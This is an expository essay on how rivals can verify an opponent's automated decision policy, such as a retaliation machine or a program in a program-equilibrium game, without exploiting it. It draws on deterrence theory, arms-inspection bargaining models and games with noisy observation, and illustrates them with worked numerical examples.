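# How rivals can verify an opponent's automated decision policy without exploiting it

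## Why an automated commitment must be seen, and what seeing it gives away

An automated commitment is a decision rule that a state, a company or a software agent hands to a machine so that the owner cannot easily decide otherwise when the time comes. The best-known examples are nuclear. They include the computer in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that launches missiles once its sensors register an attack, and the partly automatic Soviet system Perimeter. Smart contracts are a more modest commercial example. These blockchain programs release money automatically once a condition is met. A commitment may be a threat or a promise, but either way it works only on someone who believes in it. The party the owner needs to convince is often the one it least wants studying the machine.

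A policy here means a rule that fixes what an agent or machine does in each situation it may face, such as "strike if attacked, otherwise wait". The committed side has automated its policy and wants others to believe in it. Its rival is the party the policy is meant to influence, and it wants to check the policy. Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect a response that would harm it more than the act would benefit it, and it depends on credibility. In *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) treat a threat as credible when its target believes that crossing the line will bring the promised punishment, though they add that belief in an unacceptably high risk of punishment may be enough.

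A rival verifies a policy by checking that it exists and will operate as its owner says. A rival exploits a policy by using knowledge about it to evade, trigger, disable or outmanoeuvre it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that deal with one another across organisations, describes exploitation in bargaining, where one agent finds a flaw in its counterpart and builds a strategy around it. The agent with more information or ability is best placed to do this.

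### A threat its maker would not choose to carry out

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by seizing something if the defender didn't strike back, and lose 50 if it did. The defender would lose 40 by striking back and recover nothing. A defender who considers only future consequences will therefore not strike back, even if it threatened to. An attacker who can work that out will attack.

Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the printed text of a 1959 lecture, argued that a victim ordinarily has reason to doubt a threat because carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. Ellsberg named four remedies: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem (or be) irrational.

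Automation is a way of binding oneself. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, compared binding oneself to burning the bridge behind one's own army. The enemy can no longer count on what the defenders would prefer, and has to consider what they will do when they can only resist. A computer can bind its owner in a similar way. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the harmful consequences of a strike don't affect what the computer does unless someone writes them into its program.

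So the defender installs a machine that strikes back automatically. Call *p* the chance, in the attacker's estimate, that a strike will follow an attack. The attack is then worth

10 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* = 10 − 60*p*

Staying put is worth 0, so attacking is the worse choice once *p* exceeds 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. The attacker can therefore be deterred even if it thinks the machine probably won't fire. If it is deterred, the defender never incurs its loss of 40. Schelling likewise observed that a trip-wire can threaten damage out of all proportion to what it protects, because it never goes off if it deters the attack.

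Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) works out a similar threshold for the nuclear balance. Its "critical risk" is the probability of an American first strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between attacking and waiting. The feared event is a first strike rather than retaliation, but the method is the same. Ellsberg also wanted a wide margin, because American estimates of Soviet payoffs might be wrong, the payoffs might shift, and a government might act on impulse or lose control of its subordinates. A defender who raises *p* to 20 per cent has only just deterred a calculating attacker.

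A machine that the attacker has never heard of leaves *p* at zero. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, state flatly that secret capabilities cannot deter, and they quote the scientist in *Dr. Strangelove* who complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret. (The Soviet military did not tell even its own chief arms negotiator about Perimeter, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) relates.)

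Announcing the machine has limited effect, because a bluffer would announce one too. In 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling, who recounts the conversation, adds that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles to fire at Washington at the time. To convince a sceptical attacker that the chance of the machine being real is above 1 in 6, the defender has to show the attacker some evidence.

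### What an inspection can cost

Let the defender show everything. Inspectors from the attacker's side read the program, tour the sensors and go home certain that the machine will fire if left alone. They have also noticed a way to stop the trigger that works nine times in ten. The attack is now worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

and it pays again. An attacker who had seen nothing, and who gave the machine a one-in-ten chance of existing, would have arrived at the same 4. The defender has opened its most sensitive system and is no better off than if nobody had believed it.

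A threat can still deter after the attacker discovers a weakness in the machine. Write *s* for the chance that interference succeeds, and let *p* now stand for the chance that the machine would fire if nobody interfered. The chance of a strike is then *p* × (1 − *s*), and deterrence holds while that product stays above 1 in 6. If *p* is 1, deterrence holds as long as interference succeeds less than five times in six. A trick that works half the time, for example, leaves the attack worth −20 to the attacker on average. The defender could also threaten a worse strike, but to deter an attacker whose trick works nine times in ten, the strike would have to inflict a loss of more than 90 instead of 50. This calculation leaves out any loss the attacker would suffer for trying to interfere, and it assumes the attacker decides by the average outcome.

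The superpowers could parade nuclear missiles and let satellites photograph their bases at little risk, Gartzke and Lindsay argue, because knowing about a missile does little to help an enemy stop it. The systems that carry warnings and orders are more fragile, since an attacker who knows of a flaw can use it until the owner finds and repairs it. Much of an automated commitment's credibility depends on sensors, communication links and code, which are fragile in the same way.

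Arms inspectors faced this problem long before anyone proposed inspecting software. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe a transparency-security trade-off, in which the information that proves compliance may also help the observer attack. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons can also learn how to strike it. By their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War, even though it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments never got the reassurance they wanted, which contributed to the 2003 war.

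Rivals can disagree over even a small number of inspections. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while Khrushchev offered three. Inspections would have provided both assurance and opportunities for espionage. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive checks.

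### Four ways to exploit a known policy

Besides stopping the trigger, a rival that knows the policy can stay just under its threshold, feed it false inputs, or commit first to something the policy must yield to.

Any policy of responding to attacks needs a threshold for what counts as an attack. Schelling described how rivals use "salami tactics" to stay below it. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades. States stop a convoy or fly over a border, call it an accident if anyone objects, and do more if nobody does. Strategists now call this gray zone aggression, and *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025) notes that aggressors can act below the recognised threshold of war with relatively little fear of immediate escalation.

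A government facing such acts can still decide when to respond. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* finds that a gray zone crisis calls for a political decision, because neither international law nor alliance policy contains a single red line that settles the matter automatically. A machine does contain such a line, and a rival who has read the code knows exactly where it is. If the defender's machine ignores any single seizure worth less than 3, a rival can take the whole 10 without risk in four seizures of 2.5. Schelling's partial remedy was a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, which can work like a booby trap placed at random. A programmer could build in a similar random element, but the machine would then sometimes strike over a trifle.

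A rival can manipulate a program without altering it by feeding it false inputs. For example, the trader Navinder Sarao placed thousands of orders for futures on the S&P 500 share index that he did not intend to complete. The CFTC, the American futures regulator, found that these orders gave a misleading picture of supply and demand and induced others to make trades they would not otherwise have made. He then frequently traded at the distorted prices. According to Fortune (2016), the authorities held that these orders, compounded by the rapid responses of other firms' trading algorithms, contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010. How much they contributed is still disputed.

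A deceiver could trick a retaliation machine by hiding a real attack or faking one. The rival in the example has little reason to fake an attack, because it would lose 50 when the machine fired. An outsider who wishes both sides harm might do so, a danger that Schwartz and Horowitz raise. Someone once mistakenly loaded a nuclear war training tape into a live North American warning system, which then falsely indicated a launch. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that what can happen by accident is at least technically possible on purpose.

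For decades, planners seem to have thought about disabling sensors and links. Gartzke and Lindsay describe CANOPY WING, a purported American Cold War programme whose details come from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. Its measures included blocking Soviet communications immediately before an attack to prevent a counterattack, and replacing real commands with false ones in computer-simulated voices. Such an attack loses most of its value once the victim learns of it, so the attacker has a strong reason to keep it secret. The committed side may then keep relying on a deterrent that its rival knows no longer works.

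Some evidence suggests that people who hold such an advantage will use it. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

A rival who knows a policy well enough may also exploit it by committing first. Suppose the defender's machine has a sensible-looking exception: do not strike if a strike is certain to bring a further loss of 200. An attacker who reads that clause can build a machine that guarantees the loss, make sure the defender's machine detects this, and attack safely. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, uses "consequentialist" for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether someone's past malice created their options. Such an agent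 gives in to any commitment that makes resisting worse than giving in, provided it learns of the commitment in time, so others have a reason to commit early.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) examines irrevocable commitments that can depend on the content of other players' strategies. In its opening story, Britain has to respond to commitments an enemy has already made, and the paper describes moving first as a clear advantage. The defender could delete the exception, but if the attacker's machine is equally rigid, an attack would set off both machines in turn, and neither owner could stop them.

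### What the rival must check and what the owner wants to hide

Automation does not take people out of the matter altogether. Someone, as Schwartz and Horowitz note, has to design the system, activate it and, depending on the programming, refrain from overriding it. A careful rival therefore has three verification questions:

- Is the policy what its owner says it is?
- Is it the one running?
- Can its owner change it or switch it off?

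A rival's doubts about an automated policy multiply. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance of each of three things: that the owner has described the policy truthfully, that a truthfully described policy is the one running, and that the owner cannot stop it. The rival then puts the chance of a strike at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. That is below the 1 in 6 needed to deter it, so it attacks. A little over 55 per cent on each would have deterred it.

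In the example, the off switch raises the most damaging of the three doubts, because a defender who stands to lose 40 will use any switch it can reach in time. But a prudent owner still wants one, in case a sensor fails and the machine starts responding to an attack that never happened.

Promises can require even more disclosure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. They can achieve cooperation if each commits to cooperate on condition that the other has made the same commitment, but a one-sided commitment is not enough. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that such conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Research on programs that read one another assumes this full disclosure.

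The committed side usually wants to hide specific details: its thresholds, the locations of its sensors, its failure modes, and the keys that authenticate its messages. A rival who knows where the sensors are can blind or fool them. A list of failure modes may already contain the nine-in-ten trick, and a stolen key would let the rival forge an order to stand down. Monitoring AI development exposes different secrets. Daley warns that an inspector checking whether a training run stayed under an agreed limit could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which facilities support national-security work.

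Keeping some of these secrets does little to weaken deterrence. A rival can believe that a machine will fire without holding its keys, and can know how often it fails without knowing why. Thresholds are harder to withhold because, as Schelling insisted, a threat must come with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that stopping will bring no shot. A rival that doesn't know the threshold may cross it by accident, or may conclude that the strike is coming anyway and attack first. But a rival that knows the exact threshold can take whatever it wants short of it without triggering the strike.

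## Models of signalling and monitoring

Schelling came to the idea of commitment through bargaining. Suppose a seller would accept anything above 100 for a house and a buyer would pay anything up to 150. Both prefer any price in between to no sale, so each could concede and still gain, and each knows that the other could too. A buyer who could make it impossible to pay more than 101, and could prove it, would get the house for 101. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a later recollection of this work, Schelling repeated an early formulation of the idea: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

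In 1954 the American government announced a policy of "massive retaliation", under which even minor aggression against an ally could bring general nuclear war. Critics doubted that any president would choose suicide over the loss of an ally's territory. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts Schelling's answer, which was to leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". Reiter lists five tools that Schelling and later writers proposed for this: running a risk of accidental escalation, signing alliances, stationing small forces abroad as tripwires, seeming mad, and giving the decision to a machine.

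A commitment helps the party making it only if it is irreversible and reliably communicated to the rival, two conditions that Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, take from Schelling's work. A machine can largely meet the first condition. The second depends on what the rival can observe, and economists and political scientists have since modelled how much observation is enough and what it costs.

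### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat believable. A leader who ties hands makes backing down more damaging later, for example by promising the public to fight. The promise does the leader no harm if nobody challenges it. A leader who sinks costs spends resources now that the leader cannot recover, for example on mobilising troops. This spending does not affect how fighting compares with giving in later.

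The defender in the earlier example would lose 40 by striking back and recover nothing. If it arranges to lose 50 whenever it fails to strike back, striking back becomes the smaller loss and the threat becomes credible. Spending 50 on a parade beforehand would not make the threat credible, because that money would be gone whether or not the defender struck back, and striking back would still lose it another 40.

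Sunk costs work differently, by showing the attacker what sort of defender it faces. In a modified version of the example, the defender can fight to recover what it lost, at a cost of 40. A resolute defender, which values what it lost at 60, would fight, but an irresolute one, which values it at 10, would not. If a display costing 15 convinces the attacker to stay away, the resolute defender ends up with 45, which beats the 20 it would get by fighting. The irresolute defender won't spend 15 to protect something worth 10, so the attacker can infer from a display that the defender is resolute. This works only if some defenders would fight, and in the original example none would.

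In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff in equilibrium (a state of play in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone), whichever signal they use. They do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Fearon noted as a puzzle that the model's reasoning against bluffing seems sound but does not operate in every real case.

Automation is an extreme way of tying hands. Fearon's leader can still back down by accepting a penalty, whereas nobody can back down if the machine has no off switch. If the owner can switch it off without penalty, automation adds no commitment. For the commitment to hold, using the switch must carry a penalty, which in the example would have to exceed 40.

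Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later, which adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Installment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad and its risks of accident and loss of control. Reducible costs are those the sender incurs now but can offset by carrying out the threat. The owner of a retaliation machine bears the sunk cost of building it and installment costs in maintenance and accident risk, in addition to any freedom of action the owner gives up.

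Fearon's no-bluffing result holds for the pure types, but not necessarily for these mixtures. Mobilising troops, for example, sinks costs and also ties hands, because it raises the chance of winning a war. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) found that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects. A rival therefore can't infer from an expensive-looking installation that its owner has given up control.

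The two signals also differ in what a rival needs to see. A satellite can photograph a large new bunker without revealing anything about the program inside. Tying one's hands is the more persuasive signal, but confirming it requires a more dangerous inspection, because someone has to examine the code, the links and any means of override.

Reiter doubts that governments tie their hands much. He says they fear being drawn into the wrong war, so they prefer sunk costs, which add credibility while leaving them free to stay out. He also argues that no state has tried to make a commitment credible by giving computers the ability to start a war. A rival who accepts this history should initially suspect that any supposedly automatic system has an override, so the owner will need stronger evidence to persuade the rival otherwise.

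### A commitment seen through noise

Suppose the owner does install the machine, and the rival's inspection is excellent but not perfect. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage. An inspection that is right 99 times in 100 would therefore eliminate the value of committing, though intuition suggests it should preserve about 99 per cent of it.

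Bagwell's example has a leader and a follower, each choosing between two actions, S and C. (The letters come from Stackelberg and Cournot, two economists whose models of competing firms the game imitates.) The payoffs, as Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets them out, are these, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
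| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns 1 more by playing C than by playing S, whatever the follower does. The follower does best by matching the leader. If they choose at the same time, both play C and the leader gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader can play S, the follower will match it, and the leader will get 5, a gain of 1 from committing visibly.

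Suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's move, and the report is wrong one time in a hundred. The only equilibrium in pure strategies (those in which nobody randomises) is then for both to play C, as if the leader had never had the chance to move first. A follower who is certain that the leader plays S will treat a report of C as a mistake and play S anyway, so the leader does better by switching to C and collecting 6. If the follower is instead certain that the leader plays C, it will dismiss any report of S, and a leader who did play S would get only 3.

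The argument holds for any error rate above zero, because a follower who is already certain of the leader's move ignores the report. If the report is never wrong, the problem disappears, because a report of C then proves that the leader played C.

The retaliation machine fits the same pattern. Suppose it costs 1 to build and keep safe, and the defender loses 10 if the attacker seizes its prize. Whatever the attacker does, the defender is better off with an empty building than with a real machine. It saves the 1 if no attack comes, and if one does, it also avoids the 40 it would lose by retaliating. An attacker who was sure the machine was real would ignore an inspector's report that the building was empty, so the defender would do better to leave it empty. If there is any chance of a mistaken inspection, then, the only equilibrium in pure strategies is that the defender builds no machine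 and the attacker attacks.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation, as long as the noise is small. Huck and Müller give formulas for a similar game that also fit Bagwell's payoffs. If the report is wrong with probability *e*, the leader plays S with probability 1 − *e*. The follower always plays S after a report of S, and after a report of C plays S with probability

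(1 − 4*e*) / (2 − 4*e*)

When *e* is 1 per cent, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time and cheats by playing C the other 1 per cent. Because the leader cheats as often as the report errs, a report of C is equally likely to be correct or mistaken, and the follower is indifferent between S and C. The follower plays S after about 49 per cent of these reports, which makes the leader indifferent about cheating.

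The leader's average payoff is 4.99, almost all of the 5 it would get if the follower saw perfectly. At 10 per cent noise it is still about 4.88. Turocy, who calculated all the equilibria, found that the one with a high chance of commitment exists as long as the report is right at least three times in four. (It also exists if the report is wrong at least three times in four, since a reliably wrong report is as informative as a reliably right one.)

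In the machine example, when inspections are 99 per cent accurate, there is a mixed equilibrium in which the defender installs a real machine about 95 per cent of the time. The attacker stays away after a good report and attacks about 11 per cent of the time after a bad one. The defender's average loss is about 1.05, most of it the cost of the machine, compared with 10 if it has no machine and the attacker always attacks.

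The equilibrium in which nobody believes the commitment still exists, and theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection method that picks the one with commitment. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compared various learning and imitation processes and found that only one always led to the commitment outcome. Players typically ended up without commitment in the long run, even as the noise approached zero. In Huck and Müller's laboratory, however, experienced players came close to the commitment outcome. With more than two players, the reply holds in a weaker form. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) showed that, except in games with specially matched payoffs, small noise preserves at least one of the outcomes that perfect observation would allow, though it may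 eliminate others.

A rival may also have to pay to inspect its opponent's policy. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader leaves both players with the payoffs they would have if observation were impossible. A follower who is sure of what it will find won't pay for an inspection, and a leader who knows that no inspection is coming has no reason to keep its commitment. Commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational. It can also do so when the follower decides how much precision to buy. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found an equilibrium of this kind that preserves the full value of commitment.

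In these models, verification depends more on the rival's behaviour than on the quality of its instruments. An inspection disciplines the owner only if the rival might act on a bad result. If the rival has already made up its mind, better sensors won't help unless they are perfect. The problem arises only because the owner can secretly choose a cheaper policy than the one it advertises. It would not arise for a policy that costs the owner nothing extra to install and run, and does the owner no harm when it operates.

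### Bargaining over inspections

In Bagwell's game, an inspection shows the follower only what the leader has done. Coe and Vaynman's model adds the danger that the inspector will learn something useful for an attack. In their model, state A monitors state B, which might arm. The two states divide something of value in every period and discount future periods slightly.

Each period runs as follows.

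1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers a division. The costly action may be war, sanctions, covert intervention or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also brings costly conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arming. This costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes known to everyone at once.
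4. If the investment fails to produce arms, A may still detect the attempt. The chance of detection is τ, and it is higher if B is open. A never gets a false alarm.

How each side would fare in a war depends on whether B has newly armed and whether it is open to inspection. B does best if it has newly armed, less well if it has not armed and is closed, and possibly worse still if it has not armed and is open, because inspectors may have learned where it is weak. The order is reversed for A.

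Without a deal, B arms and stays closed to avoid giving A an advantage in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that B isn't hiding its arming, since everyone knows about it in this equilibrium. Secrecy on its own is therefore poor evidence of cheating.

A deal can spare both sides the cost of arming and of the response to it. B promises not to arm, and A offers a more generous division in return. Take first a deal without inspections, in which A relies on its own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal is possible if and only if

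δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *G* ≥ −*k* + δ × λ × (*W* − *V*)

Here δ is the weight each side gives to the next period, and *G* is the total that both sides save by having a deal. *W* is the value of war to B once it has armed, and *V* is what B gets if the deal breaks down before B has armed. The left-hand side is the most that B can lose by cheating, weighted by the chance that A finds out, either by detecting the attempt or because the arms appear. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, after deducting the cost.

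Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let δ be 0.9, which makes the whole stream of future periods worth 10. Arming costs 0.2 and succeeds one time in ten. War now would be worth 5.5 to A and 3.5 to B, destroying the remaining 1, while a newly armed B would get 9 from war. With these figures A would rather fight than let B arm, so a deal saves the 1 that war would destroy. The condition becomes

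0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ 0.295

and a deal needs a detection chance of just over 25 per cent. This minimum is the transparency requirement. If A's satellites would catch only 10 per cent of attempts, B would cheat, and A, knowing this, would offer nothing.

B could then admit inspectors. If they learned only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting cheating was. But what inspectors learn may also improve A's prospects in war, so a deal must also meet a security requirement, which is that inspection must not help A so much that A prefers to attack.

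B can always expel the inspectors and start arming. In the example that option is worth

−0.2/0.9 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.83

so a deal has to leave B at least that much, and at most 6.17 of the 10 remains for A. Once inspections make war worth more than 6.17 to A, no division can satisfy both sides.

Suppose now that every 10 percentage points of detection above the satellites' 10 per cent transfers some war value from B to A. If it transfers 0.075, any detection chance from about 27 per cent to almost 100 per cent will support a deal. If it transfers 0.375, keeping B honest takes at least 36 per cent, while anything above 28 per cent makes an attack too attractive to A. No level of openness meets both requirements, even though both states would be better off with a deal. (The minimum rises along with the transfer because exposure makes B's punishment position worse, and arming becomes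 more attractive by comparison.)

The severity of the conflict depends on what inspectors must examine and what else is kept there. Small, fast or easily disguised activities require more intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing nuclear material, which is made slowly in a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Verifying the second ban would require inspecting many military bases, where inspectors would also find other secrets.

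### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three sets of negotiations. In Iraq after the Gulf War, one organisation, the Special Security Office, both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors had to question the people who guarded him. They also needed access to the palaces where he slept, because these were big enough to hide weapons work. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites tied to Saddam's security, but senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

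Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and the treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory making civil aeroplanes could soon make bombers. Inspections could have worked, since the Allies had already used them to supervise German disarmament. But Britain's stocks of war material had in some respects fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this acceptable only while other countries didn't know. British ministers feared that if inspections revealed the shortage, France would stop trusting Britain's promise to help defend it.

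A proposed Cold War freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded later, after satellites had made each side much better at monitoring the other without its help. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to sensitive American factories. A later American proposal limited intrusive inspection to one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding bureaucratic incompetence. The two governments then signed the treaty, although both knew that some violations might go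 undetected.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure is the total for races in which the trade-off sometimes arose, not the amount of spending it caused. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off was probably responsible for a substantial portion of the failures. The missile talks are the most persuasive case, because the same two rivals failed and then succeeded on much the same subject after the inspection plan changed. But other things changed at the same time, including the Soviet leadership's opinion of its own military.

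### Applying an arms model to a decision policy

Coe and Vaynman studied weapons, and applying their model to automated decision policies is an inference that nobody has tested as they tested the original. Some of the model carries over well. An owner can change software quickly, in many places and without visible construction, which raises the transparency requirement. Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar power. The security requirement is likely to be strict too. Inspectors at a missile factory may be able to look at one production line and avoid the next, but the lines of code that prove how a program will respond may also show how to fool it.

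In the model, successful arming becomes public immediately because a newly armed state wants to use its new bargaining power. But the owner of a retaliation machine who secretly adds an off switch has a strong incentive to hide it, so the rival may learn of it only in a crisis. Verification is therefore harder than the model suggests.

The motives also differ. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections never reveal anything that helps the inspected state, reasoning that the state would already have disclosed it. But an automated commitment is valuable to its owner only when the rival confirms it, and the owner may be unable to prove it alone. The owner therefore has a reason, which an arming state in the model lacks, to welcome some inspection. It may accept a certain loss of security in return for being believed, as the earlier calculation with *p* and *s* allowed.

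Coe and Vaynman also suggest ways to reduce the trade-off. One is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the inspected state has complied. This would in principle satisfy both requirements, but the inspected state may fear that its rival will infiltrate the third party, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq, and the rival may fear that the third party will keep quiet about violations.

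### Choosing what to reveal

An owner can reveal part of a system and conceal the rest. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines how states choose which secret military capabilities to reveal in peacetime. Revealing a capability can influence a rival, but it also gives the rival a chance to develop countermeasures, so the choice depends on how the political gain compares with the military loss. Coe and Vaynman cite formal work by Lindsey and by Slantchev in which a state may hide its strength, even when this leads to war, because revealing it would prompt effective countermeasures.

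Suppose the defender has a hidden back-up launcher that would work 60 per cent of the time and that, as before, any chance of a strike above 1 in 6 deters the attacker. If the attacker, on learning of the launcher, could halve its chance of working, the remaining 30 per cent would still deter, so the defender should reveal it. If the attacker could cut that chance by nine-tenths, only 6 per cent would remain, and the defender would lose a working launcher without deterring the attacker. The decision depends on how likely the launcher would be to work once the attacker knew about it, which the defender has to estimate before the attacker has tried to defeat it.

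An attacker with secret access to a command system must also choose whether to reveal that access, and it will want to keep quiet for the reasons Gartzke and Lindsay gave. In a crisis, the defender then makes no concessions because it trusts the system, and the attacker cannot correct that mistake without losing its advantage. Inspections can create this situation by accident, since the system's owner doesn't know what the visiting experts noticed.

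A rival may not need to disable anything if it can gain ground without triggering a response under the policy. The political scientist Dan Altman has found that since the First World War, states have taken territory far more often by seizing it as a fait accompli than by extracting it with threats. *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) describes crises as contests in which each side looks for moves that gain ground without crossing the other's red line on the use of force. During the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the Soviet Union closed the land routes without attacking the Western garrisons, and the Western powers supplied the city by air, which left the Soviet Union to decide whether to fire on the aircraft.

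This record concerns red lines that people enforced, usually with some discretion. A program has less discretion, and it can also have gaps if its programmers fail to foresee a move or its sensors cannot confirm who made it. Hiding the threshold seems to be a remedy. Suppose the machine's threshold is a secret number between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and the machine strikes if a single seizure is worth at least that much. A seizure worth 1 then has a 10 per cent chance of bringing a loss of 50. That is an expected loss of 5 for a gain of 1, which is a bad bet if the rival plans to stop there.

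A patient rival wouldn't stop there. If the first seizure of 1 brings no strike, the threshold must be higher than 1, and the rival can take the remaining 9 in equal slices without risk. The whole plan is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

and smaller slices make it better still. A threshold that stays the same can't remain hidden from someone willing to test it. The machine could instead draw a new threshold for each incident, so that surviving one seizure would teach the rival nothing about the next, and every seizure of 1 would lose it about 4 on average. But the machine would then answer one in ten incidents of that size with a full strike, including those that happened by mistake.

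## Program equilibrium, where each side reads the other's whole policy

Hiding a threshold only slows a patient rival down. Game theorists have also studied full disclosure, where each side reads the other's whole policy. In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input, then picks an action in an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

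The set-up assumes that the code a player reads is the code that runs, and that its owner can't change it or switch it off. This settles two of the three verification questions. The player still has to work out what the code will do, which is difficult when the code's decision depends on a prediction of what the player's own program will do.

### A program that cooperates with its own copy

The Prisoner's Dilemma can have these payoffs, with the row player's first:

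| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so two players who choose actions directly both defect and get 1 each.

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that does better. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) presented it again, according to the history in Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. Tennenholtz's paper gave program equilibrium its name. The program itself goes by CliqueBot, a name from Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, because it cooperates only with a clique of exact copies. (It needs its own text for the comparison,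 and programmers have long known how to write programs that reproduce themselves.)

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program, even one that always cooperates, faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

### Which outcomes programs can sustain

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates a general result of this kind, which Tennenholtz proved. A set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the players must be able to produce those payoffs through their choice of actions, with each randomising independently if necessary. Second, each player must get at least its minimax payoff, which is the most it can secure when the others act to minimise its payoff.

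The programs that achieve this resemble CliqueBot. Each checks whether the other is exactly the specified program. If it is, the program plays its assigned strategy. Otherwise, it plays the strategy that most limits the other player's payoff, so a player who deviates gets only its minimax payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is 1, so the theorem allows some very unequal outcomes. Suppose that, against each other, one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 40 per cent of the time. The first gets 1.2 on average and the second gets 3.6. If each program defects against any other program, the player getting 1.2 has no reason to switch programs, because switching would bring it at most 1.

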